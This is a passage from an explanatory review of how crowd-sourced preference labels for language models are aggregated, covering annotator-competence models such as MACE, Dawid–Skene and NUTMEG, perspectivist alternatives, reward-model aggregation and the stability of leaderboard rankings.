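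This seems to conflict with Li's proof, in the same paper, that adding a weak judge can never make the best possible estimate worse. But the proof assumes that the judges' accuracies are known and their mistakes are independent. The 38 judges come from only nine model families, and the weighted vote counts a mistake shared by several models in the same family as separate pieces of evidence. This made the full panel badly overconfident. Its log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.22, whereas giving every answer a probability of 50% would have scored 0.69.

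Li then used the known answers to recalibrate the probabilities, and the full panel had a lower log loss than the best three or five judges on all four benchmarks. Li therefore advises against discarding weak judges.

There is reason to doubt this result, because after recalibration even a simple majority vote on JudgeBench went from 70.4% to 100% accuracy. Rescaling a vote count can't reveal which majorities are wrong. The most likely explanation is that the correct answer always had the same code in the data, so the recalibration learned to predict that code regardless of the judges' votes.

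Li's simulation of 30 judges, whose accuracy averaged 70%, is more useful. When the judges were almost equally skilled, weighting the votes of all 30 was 3.2 points more accurate than keeping only the best half or third. When their skill varied widely, both approaches were nearly perfect.

Researchers who collect subjective judgements have no correct answers they can use to find the best three annotators. A sensible default is to remove annotators only on evidence other than disagreement, such as impossibly fast answers.

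### Checks that avoid the circularity

Researchers can test whether competence modelling helps without collecting new data. They hide two of the five votes on each comparison, use MACE and a majority vote separately to infer labels from the other three, and count how often each method's labels match the hidden votes. Hiding only one vote would put the majority vote at a disadvantage, because four votes can tie. The competence estimates can't benefit from coincidences in the hidden votes, because MACE isn't fitted to them. Paun and colleagues used a similar test to compare annotator models.

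Hidden votes are noisy, so the rate at which labels match them understates an improvement in the labels. With two equally common answers, the match rate rises by the gain in label accuracy multiplied by the annotators' average competence. At a competence of 0.44, which an alpha of 0.19 implies, raising label accuracy from 86% to 90% would raise the match rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of votes, and CrowdRAG-25 has 6,760 per criterion.

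Another check is to infer the labels twice from different people. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, had 18 crowd workers judge which side each of 98 newspaper comments took in a debate. They split the votes on each comment into two groups of nine by submission time, ran MACE on each group separately, and compared the two sets of labels as if they came from two experts. They also drew smaller samples from each group to find how many workers they needed. They settled on five workers and left out about the least certain 5% of comments, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.58.

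This kappa measures the reliability of inferred labels, whereas the alpha of 0.41 in CrowdRAG-25 measures the reliability of single votes. The same method can test whether weighting helps. Suppose two groups of five equally skilled people judge the same comparisons with an alpha of 0.19. Each group's majority vote would be right 86% of the time, and kappa between the two groups' labels would be about 0.52. If MACE's labels for each group were right 90% of the time, kappa would be 0.64.

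CrowdRAG-25 would need five more votes per pair for this test. At $0.06 per judgement, adding them to 500 pairs would cost $150 per criterion. A hundred pairs would be too few to distinguish 0.52 from 0.64 reliably. The two groups should also consist of different people, because anyone in both would bring the same habits to both sets of labels.

Checks that use hidden votes or split groups can both miss a bias that many annotators share. If many annotators prefer longer outputs regardless of quality, a model that gives those annotators more weight will predict hidden votes well, and both groups will produce the same wrong labels. Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the pool's ordinary votes.

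Planted test questions provide evidence of annotators' competence if their answers are known independently. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), a study in which crowd workers compared pairs of arguments, discarded the judgements of anyone who failed at least 30% of the test questions or had an average kappa below 0.15. In later rounds, the test questions were pairs on which at least 90% of annotators had agreed. This made them partly circular, since they tested whether someone agreed with the crowd on easy cases. The remaining annotators had an average kappa of 0.42.

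Researchers can avoid this by damaging one of two similar responses in a known way. Shuffling its paragraphs makes it harder to follow, and deleting half its details makes its coverage shallower. Milder damage makes a harder control. If researchers leave the controls out of the MACE analysis, they can check whether annotators with high estimated competence also do better on them.

Controls have to be frequent enough for the amount of work each person does. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments, 2% of the items were controls, and the researchers paused and retrained any of their 14 annotators whose agreement fell too low. That rate can work for a small team that labels thousands of items, but a questionnaire of only 16 pairs would include a control about one time in three.

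Experts can also judge a random sample of comparisons without seeing the inferred labels. This shows roughly how often the labels are right, including on pairs that looked clear. Comparing MACE with a majority vote is more efficient if experts judge only the pairs on which the two differ, because they usually give the same label. If the experts side with MACE on at least 33 of 50 such pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation. Several experts should judge each pair, since they may disagree too or have different priorities from the crowd.

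### Competence estimates in preference training

Developers want labels that produce better models, so they can also train one model on each set of labels and compare the models. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this using only the helpfulness judgements from MultiPref and the individual HelpSteer2 ratings.

Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has two parts. It uses Dawid–Skene to infer whether each comparison is a win for A, a win for B or a tie, and drops the ties. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. An annotator's reliability is their estimated chance of giving the correct answer, averaged over the three true labels. Let P be the share of total reliability behind one output, leaving out people who voted for a tie. The weight of the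 comparison is then:

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½(tanh(s) + 1)

A unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88. If four equally reliable annotators split three to one, the weight is 0.59, and if they split evenly, it is 0.50. Disputed comparisons therefore count for more than half as much as unanimous ones.

Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with labels that count every annotator equally. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. The researchers measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 also has a win rate adjusted for answer length.

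The table shows the win rates for Llama 3 trained with DPO on MultiPref, including the tests that left out one part of the method:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Every annotator counted equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without low-confidence votes | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
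| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene labels. Used alone, the weights made little difference or made results worse, but they added about one point when combined with those labels.

But the Dawid–Skene step also changed the amount of training data. On MultiPref, it raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177. On HelpSteer2, ties rose from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to ambiguous comparisons that Dawid–Skene labels as ties but a simple vote forces into a win for one side. That is plausible, because Dawid–Skene can infer a tie from split votes.

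The improvement could also come just from dropping close comparisons, which doesn't require estimating anyone's competence. A fair test would drop the same number of comparisons, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, but Huang and colleagues didn't run one. The closest test they ran removed the 4% of votes that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses, and this produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. The smaller dataset also explains why training was 19% faster with RGPO, though the paper attributes the speedup to cleaner data and better weighting.

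RGPO improved 32 of 36 results across both datasets, both models and all three training methods, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. The gains averaged 8.3 percentage points with SimPO but only 1.1 with DPO and IPO. Some of the SimPO gains came from repairing failed training. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO raised it to 26.1%, still below the rate before preference training.

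An average gain of 1.1 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Changing one setting, which controls how steeply the weights rise with agreement, moved Llama's results by 2 to 3 points. The paper lists only one random seed, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the same training. The benchmarks also use language models as judges, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the new models' answers.

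The HelpSteer2 results are even weaker evidence about competence. The dataset does not identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as a person. This grouped around 1,000 crowd workers into six "annotators", whose estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions behave differently enough to be informative.

A simpler explanation for at least some of these differences is how the data was collected. Responses received a fourth and fifth rating only when the first ratings were far apart, so disputed responses make up a larger share of the later positions. Dawid–Skene has no term for difficulty, so its estimates would show this as a difference between raters.

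MultiPref identifies its annotators, and most had an estimated reliability between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores, below 0.4, mainly belonged to people who had judged very few comparisons. Removing them as bad annotators would have been a mistake, because the model had too little data on them. A hierarchical model would have kept their estimates near the average.

*RE-PO* (2025) describes a similar method that learns each MultiPref annotator's reliability during preference training. The method found a reliable majority and gave less weight to the votes of a smaller group. The paper also reports gains on AlpacaEval 2. These results give some independent support for using competence estimates in training, but the gains again depend on an automated judge.

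The same data could be used for a test based on human votes. Kaufmann and colleagues scored reward models on MultiPref against the majority vote of the human annotators and repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds, which shows how much the results vary by chance. The majority vote would be an unfair standard for a competence model, because every justified correction of the majority would count as an error. Scoring the reward models against individual votes on comparisons left out of training would avoid this.

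## What if annotators disagree because they want different things?

Competence models assume one true label per comparison, so they can only treat a difference in taste as error. They differ in how they handle the smaller group's votes.

Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two outputs and 20% always prefer the longer one. There are no ties, and the researchers name the outputs A and B at random. The larger group casts most of the votes, so the labels that best fit the data mark the shorter output as the "true" answer.

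### How MACE and Dawid–Skene treat a careful minority

In MACE, an annotator votes for A with probability:

- θ + (1 − θ) · ξ(A) if the true label is A
- (1 − θ) · ξ(A) if the true label is B

The first value is never smaller than the second because Hovy and colleagues assume that guesses are independent of the true label. A vote for A therefore can't lower the odds of A, so MACE can't represent someone who recognizes the shorter output and always votes against it.

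A member of the smaller group always votes against the inferred label, so only the second kind of probability applies to their votes. It is highest when θ is 0. If they vote for A and B equally often, the best ξ is 0.5 for each answer, and 20 of their votes have a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. MACE therefore gives this person a competence of 0, the same as someone who flips coins, and their votes have no effect on the inferred labels.

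Dawid–Skene fits the same votes much better because it has separate probabilities for each true label. With e(A, B) = e(B, A) = 1, meaning the person always gives the opposite answer, the 20 votes have a probability of 1. A vote for A multiplies the odds of A over B by e(A, A)/e(B, A). Here that ratio is below 1, so the person's vote for A is evidence for B.

To allow for occasional slips, suppose everyone follows their own taste 95% of the time. Two members of the larger group vote for A on some comparison, and three members of the smaller group vote for B:

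| Method | Label | Odds of A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | B | – |
| MACE | A | 361 to 1 |
| Dawid–Skene | A | about 2.5 million to 1 |

In both MACE and Dawid–Skene, each vote for A multiplies the odds of A by 19. The three votes for B have no effect in MACE, but in Dawid–Skene each one also multiplies the odds of A by 19. Dawid–Skene therefore assigns A a higher probability when more members of the smaller group vote for B.

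When five annotators are drawn at random from this pool, the smaller group has a majority on about 6% of comparisons. Majority voting selects that group's preferred label in those cases only because of which annotators happened to be drawn, and a competence model replaces even those labels with the larger group's preference.

Real tastes usually overlap. The table shows what happens to a careful annotator whose taste conflicts with the inferred labels on only some comparisons. The weights are in log odds, as before, and assume that the two answers are equally common:

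| Share of comparisons with a conflict | Competence in MACE | Weight in MACE | Weight in Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | −2.20 |

The models differ only when an annotator disagrees with the labels more than half the time. Below that point, both treat an annotator with somewhat unusual tastes as somewhat careless.

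In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu argue that annotators who reverse the labels are valuable once a model has identified them. They score annotators by (α + β − 1)², where α is the chance of answering A when A is true and β is the chance of answering B when B is true. Someone who guesses scores 0, while a perfect annotator and one who is always wrong both score 1. Raykar and Yu call annotators who reverse labels "malicious", but you can't tell from the votes alone whether a person is malicious, misread the question or likes long answers.

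Inverting these votes helps predict what the larger group prefers, because a person who reliably wants the opposite is as informative about that preference as a member of the group. However, it makes no sense if the label is meant to represent everyone. Researchers can prevent the inversion by ruling out annotators who do worse than chance, but Dawid–Skene then ignores the smaller group much as MACE does.

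An inverted matrix is still a useful warning, because guessing rarely produces one. Someone guessing between two answers on 16 comparisons has a 1% chance of matching the label three times or fewer. It is worth asking annotators with inverted matrices to explain a few of their choices before dismissing them.

### NUTMEG: a true label for each group

Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to preserve disagreements between groups while still filtering out guesses. It modifies MACE by giving each comparison a separate true label for each group of annotators. An annotator who isn't guessing reports their own group's label. NUTMEG models competence and guessing habits the same way MACE does.

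The probability of a group's label is therefore the same product as in MACE, but taken over only that group's votes. NUTMEG treats the groups' labels as independent, so fitting it is equivalent to running MACE separately on each group. If nobody from a group judged a comparison, NUTMEG can estimate that group's label from other comparisons on which the remaining groups gave the same answers.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where the true opinions are known. They created 150 annotators, split 80/20 into a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible answers. Each item received five votes, so the average annotator judged about 17 items, close to the 16 pairs a typical CrowdRAG-25 worker judged. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed from 0% to 100%, and the average rate of guessing from 0% to 25%.

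NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. These averages include runs in which the groups disagreed on most items, so the gap would probably be smaller on data with few such items. As disagreement between the groups increased, MACE, Dawid–Skene and the majority vote became less accurate at inferring the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups.

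The model was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and the gap widened as annotators guessed more. With five votes per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items have no minority vote and another 41% have exactly one. The model can't compare a single vote with others from the same group, so it can't distinguish an opinion from a guess.

A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with the groups disagreeing on 20% of items and annotators guessing 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five votes per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its labels. Using the majority's true labels for the minority would have been right 80% of the time. When the minority made up 10%, even 15 votes per item did not reach 92%. Recruiting more people from the small group is therefore much cheaper than collecting more votes from everyone.

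NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed, because some guesses looked like differences of opinion. A simple check is to assign annotators to groups at random, run the model again and see how much disagreement it estimates between the random groups.

The evidence from real data is mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known gender, age, race and education rated how polite or offensive texts were. They trained classifiers on different versions of the labels and measured how closely the predictions matched the spread of each group's votes among annotators who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on MACE's labels, majority votes or the raw votes. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

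The politeness result doesn't show how much the labels themselves helped, because the classifiers trained on MACE and majority labels made a single prediction for everyone, while the NUTMEG classifiers made one for each group. The researchers also left out groups that supplied 5% or less of the votes, which are the groups most likely to be outvoted.

**The groups have to be known, and their members have to agree.** NUTMEG treats a dissenter within a group the same way MACE treats a dissenter in the whole pool. Jha quotes a similar assumption from MultiPref, that annotators of the same type don't vary, but MultiPref's experts often disagreed with one another. Some of that disagreement may be noise, but the experts clearly don't all have the same taste.

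Demographic groups may also be the wrong way to divide annotators. There is little reason to expect a preference for bullet points to follow gender or education. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, concludes that annotators' backgrounds matter most for socially charged judgements such as toxicity, and often explain little of the disagreement elsewhere. It warns against predicting an individual's answer from a group's average (the ecological fallacy), and notes that collecting personal data for this purpose creates privacy risks.

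Another option is to infer the groups from the votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calculates Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both labelled, then clusters annotators who tend to agree. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin texts, this sorted 11 annotators into three clusters. Across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, models trained on the clusters' labels did better than models trained on a majority vote or on each annotator separately.

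But Belay and colleagues scored these models against majority-vote labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the clusters represent minority views. They also set the number of clusters by the smallest number of votes on any item, which is unrelated to how many tastes exist. The method also needs annotators who judged many of the same items, and in CrowdRAG-25 most pairs of workers had none in common.

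### Keeping the votes instead of one label

Perspectivist approaches preserve annotators' different answers instead of reducing them to one. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes two reasons for doing this: some disagreements are important to capture, and combined labels often misrepresent a population's opinions even when the annotators are diverse.

The simplest approach is to keep the distribution of votes, so a comparison with three votes for A and two for B is labelled 60% A. This needs no model and no annotator identities, but five votes give only a rough estimate. If 20% of people prefer B, all five votes will still go to A about a third of the time. Annotators who guess also push the distribution towards an even split.

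An ordinary reward model may not distinguish a controversial comparison from a clear one, even when it is trained on every vote. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap between the two outputs' predicted rewards. In the version trained on combined scores, the average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite outputs. A language model trained with these rewards would learn to favor one side of a dispute almost as firmly as the winner of a clear comparison.

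Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each output. These models detected disputed pairs better than ordinary reward models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions show that people will disagree, but not who wants which output.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates confusion matrices as in Dawid–Skene, but keeps the probability that each label is correct instead of choosing the most probable label. If an output has a 60% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of being partly correct and a 30% chance of being wrong, it receives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 points. A system's score is the average over its outputs.

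The aim is a ranking that changes little when different annotators take part. On MT-Bench, the researchers repeatedly drew subsets of annotators and measured how much each system's rank varied. The average standard deviation was 0.26 places with a majority vote, 0.22 with Dawid–Skene labels and 0.20 with StableVal. On two datasets with only two systems each, all methods gave perfectly stable rankings. On a medical dataset with only 78 ratings, StableVal was less stable than the majority vote (0.59 against 0.50).

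The MT-Bench result is weaker evidence about disagreement than it seems. Bonagiri and colleagues converted each comparison into two ratings, "correct" for the winner and "incorrect" for the loser. An answer that beats a weak model's answer and loses to a strong model's therefore gets conflicting ratings, even if every annotator would agree on both comparisons.

StableVal also assumes one true level of correctness. Its 65% reflects the model's uncertainty about the truth, not the share of people who like the output. In the earlier example, three of five annotators wanted B, but a Dawid–Skene model is almost certain of A, so B would receive almost no credit. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could obscure minority perspectives. A very stable ranking doesn't rule this out, because a method that ignores the same people every time can produce one.

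**Modelling each annotator** does not assume a shared truth. *Beyond Consensus* describes two main designs. In one, a neural network reads the text and has a separate output for each annotator. In the other, the network learns a list of numbers describing each annotator's tendencies. The second design works better when there are thousands of annotators with few votes each. Researchers can then predict how any chosen mix of annotators would vote. In jury learning, one such method, the user must specify whose opinions count.

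These models need annotator identities, and they can learn a careless annotator's habits as if they were opinions. According to the survey, the most successful methods have let annotators differ but pulled each annotator's estimate towards the wider population. The hierarchical models described earlier do the same for competence.

Researchers can also report results by group, such as the share of teachers and the share of students who preferred each system. This is easy to understand and doesn't require a competence model. But with 100 independent votes in a group, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The developer also still has to decide which group to follow.

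### What preference training does with mixed tastes

Developers who train a reward model on every annotator's votes are aggregating the annotators' preferences, even if they never chose a method for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard Bradley–Terry approach ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is, in effect, the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any output any score.

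Suppose 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. That may be a sensible compromise, since B is everyone's first or second choice. But the result depends on which other outputs are in the data. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would score highest.

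Taking a majority vote before training also changes the winner. A wins both of its comparisons by 60 to 40, and the training data then leaves out the preferences of the 40% who like it least. MACE would have the same effect if its labels followed the larger group. Aggregating each comparison before training therefore affects whose preferences count, as well as removing noise.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Few crowd workers would have a reason to do this, but organized users of a public voting site might.

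Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit to 80% of users by one unit and raises it for the other 20% by twenty units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but users would vote 80 to 20 against including it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

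Their own method learns a distribution of scores for each output. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The drop correctly indicated that annotators had used different standards.

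They also scored each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalizes responses that some people would strongly dislike. The best version scored the harmful response higher on 13% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. This cautious rule suits safety better than style, where it would favor bland answers that nobody dislikes.

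### One label or several?

Using a single label has practical advantages. A chatbot has to give some reply to a user it knows nothing about, and a developer has to decide which version to release. Training on every vote also means including careless ones. *Beyond Consensus* cites research on four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. In the politeness test by Ivey and colleagues, training on the raw votes gave worse predictions than training on aggregated labels.

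A developer who has to choose one default reply can still keep the individual votes, and could choose, for example, the reply that the fewest people strongly dislike. If a dataset contains only inferred labels, nobody can later check whose views the aggregation left out. Many systems can also adapt to the user or ask what an unclear prompt means. Zhang and colleagues found that automated judges tend to pick a clear winner even where people disagree, which can penalize a model for asking a clarifying question.

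Much depends on the criterion. The following division is a judgement, but it fits the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified:

| What annotators judge | Is there plausibly a right answer? |
|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Yes, and sources can often settle it |
| Breadth and depth of coverage | Mostly, because people can list what each output covers |
| Whether an output answers the prompt | Yes if the prompt is clear, otherwise it depends on what the user meant |
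| Logical coherence | Partly: a contradiction is an error, but ease of reading depends on the reader |
| Length, format and technical level | No, unless the instructions specify a reader or purpose |
| Quality of creative writing | No, apart from clear failures to follow the prompt |
| Whether to refuse a request | Not one that votes can settle, since it depends on the developer's policy |
| Overall quality | Only if one output is better in nearly every respect |

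MACE and Dawid–Skene suit the first few rows. For length, format or creative writing, the distribution of votes is more informative. Overall quality is the hardest case because votes can reflect both errors and tastes. An annotator who missed a false statement and one who noticed it but valued clarity more can cast the same vote.

Better instructions can move a question up the table. "Which explanation is clearer?" has different answers for a physicist and a schoolchild. "Which explanation would a 12-year-old with no physics lessons understand better?" is still hard, but annotators are at least trying to answer the same question, so a bad answer is a mistake rather than a different preference.

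## Do noisy labels change which model ranks first?

Two sets of labels can disagree on many individual comparisons and still rank the models in the same order. A ranking averages thousands of labels, so errors that affect all models alike mostly cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that favor one model, and if these put the models in the wrong order, collecting more votes only makes that order look more certain.

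### Random errors and errors that favor one model

Suppose a model deserves to win a share w of its comparisons, there are no ties, and a fraction e of the labels flips at random. The model keeps 1 − e of the wins it deserves and gains e of the comparisons it should have lost:

measured win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = w(1 − 2e) + e

If random errors flip 15% of labels, true win rates of 60%, 55% and 50% become observed win rates of 57%, 53.5% and 50%. The order is the same but the gaps are 30% smaller, so it takes about twice as many comparisons to detect them. Random flips would reverse the order only if they affected more than half of the labels.

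Bradley–Terry rankings are slightly less safe, because label flips shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose model A's true score is 3 points above that of a weak reference model, which it beats 95% of the time. Model B's true score is only 2.5 points above the reference, but the two are never compared directly. Instead, B beats a middling model 78% of the time, and the middling model beats the reference 78% of the time. If 10% of labels flip, these win rates fall to 86% and 72%, and the estimated scores become 1.83 for A and 1.91 for B, which puts B first. This can't happen if both models are compared with the same opponents equally often.

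Errors that favor one model are more serious than random ones. Suppose X's answer is better than Y's in 48% of comparisons, but X writes the longer answer 80% of the time. If 10% of votes go to the longer answer regardless of quality, X's measured win rate is 0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 80% = 51.2%. If those votes were coin flips instead, it would be 48.2%. With 10,000 votes the margin of error is about one percentage point, so X would look like the clear winner.

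A change in voters' standards that affects every model equally does not change which model ranks first. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed since their release. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

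### Length and formatting on leaderboards

Public leaderboards try to remove the effect of style by adding the differences in length and formatting between answers to the Bradley–Terry model. A model's score then estimates how often it would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes this adjustment for Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and reports that it changed the ranking. According to Arena, length was the dominant factor.

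In a smaller arena, style accounted for nearly all of the top model's lead. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared these chatbots with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's model scored 1,182 points and the best of the ten scored 1,161. After adjustment for style, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094.

The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in that study, but this doesn't prove that voters liked length itself. Better models may write longer answers, and longer answers tend to have more lists and bold text. Once the ranking model included all of these, the separate effect of length in the first round was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

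In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) made a similar adjustment to about 137,000 votes from a French government arena. Adjusting for formatting alone moved the second-placed model to 15th. Also adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted rankings did not clearly match outside benchmarks any better than the raw ranking did. A longer answer can be more complete, so removing the effect of length may also remove some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both raw and adjusted rankings.

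### Different annotators, same ranking

Hiring different annotators is another way to get different labels, and Jha tested how much this matters. From MultiPref, Jha took the 2,885 comparisons (28% of the total) on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. MT-Bench allowed a similar test, with the benchmark's authors as one pool and recruited experts as the other:

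| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with both pools unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools chose different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank, out of six | 0 | 0 |

The rankings can be identical because reversals that help one model offset reversals that help the other. If the pools choose opposite winners in 9 of every 100 comparisons between two models, and 5 of these reversals help one model while 4 help the other, the win rate changes by only one percentage point.

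Two people per pool are too few to show that experts and crowd workers want different things. Even if all four annotators came from a single pool and each was independently right 82% of the time, the two pairs would choose opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where both were unanimous. Comparisons with two votes for each output offer a simple check. If the pools don't differ, the two experts should agree in about a third of these comparisons, because there are three ways to divide four people into pairs. A clearly higher share would be evidence that the pools differ.

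**Breaking ties within a pool.** Because the two experts on a comparison often disagreed, any ranking based on the full dataset needs a rule for split pools. Jha tried several. "A, then B, then tie", for example, means that the label is A if either annotator chose A:

| Rule | Different labels | Opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only unanimous pools | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
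| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

For the same votes, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%. The 2.5% and 9.2% figures almost certainly come from the same 265 or so comparisons, divided first by all 10,461 comparisons and then by the 2,885 unanimous ones. Only the last rule changed the ranking, and Jha attributes that change to the data favoring B over A by 1.78 to 1. Counting split votes as ties avoids giving either side an advantage.

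Ranking six models with wide gaps between them is an easy test. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would produce shifts of roughly one point. Most of the movement therefore probably reflects a real difference between the experts and the crowd workers.

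For two neighbouring models to swap places, the difference between their shifts has to exceed the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. One pair in Jha's ranking was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha then spread more models evenly over the same range of win rates and estimated the chance that at least one would change rank:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | At least one changes rank | Second overtakes first |
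|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% | 6% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | over 99.9% | 34% |

The last column applies the same assumptions to only the top two models. On a large leaderboard, some ranks will almost certainly change, but first place is much less likely to change unless the leaders are close.

These estimates assume that the pool affects each model independently, that the shifts follow a normal distribution, and that they would be equally large on other leaderboards. Jha supports the estimates mainly by showing that resampling the real comparisons displaced a model 28% of the time, which matches the formula's result. But the formula gives 28% only for evenly spaced models. With the actual gaps (11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points), it gives about 60%, so the match looks like a coincidence. Crowded leaderboards are more fragile, but the exact percentages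 are not reliable.

### How few votes can change first place

The top models on public leaderboards have very similar scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena in May 2026. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time (the paper gives 53%, which doesn't fit that scale). The average gap between neighbouring models was therefore about one point, or 0.14 percentage points of win rate.

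When the top models are close, a handful of votes can decide which ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for those that most affected the ranking. Removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

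Upsets like these have so much influence because each vote pulls on a Bradley–Terry score in proportion to how surprising it is. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up, so a careless click on an obvious pair does more damage than one on a close pair. But deleting surprising votes would also delete sincere ones, such as those from people who prefer the weaker model's shorter answer.

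On MT-Bench, 92 of 3,355 votes had to be removed to change first place. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the ranking is this robust because MT-Bench has expert annotators and carefully written questions. Wide gaps between its six models are at least as good an explanation, since the researchers also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested both removing and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes was enough to change which model ranked first. When limited to removals, their search removed five votes to change first place, although two are enough, so it doesn't always find the smallest set.

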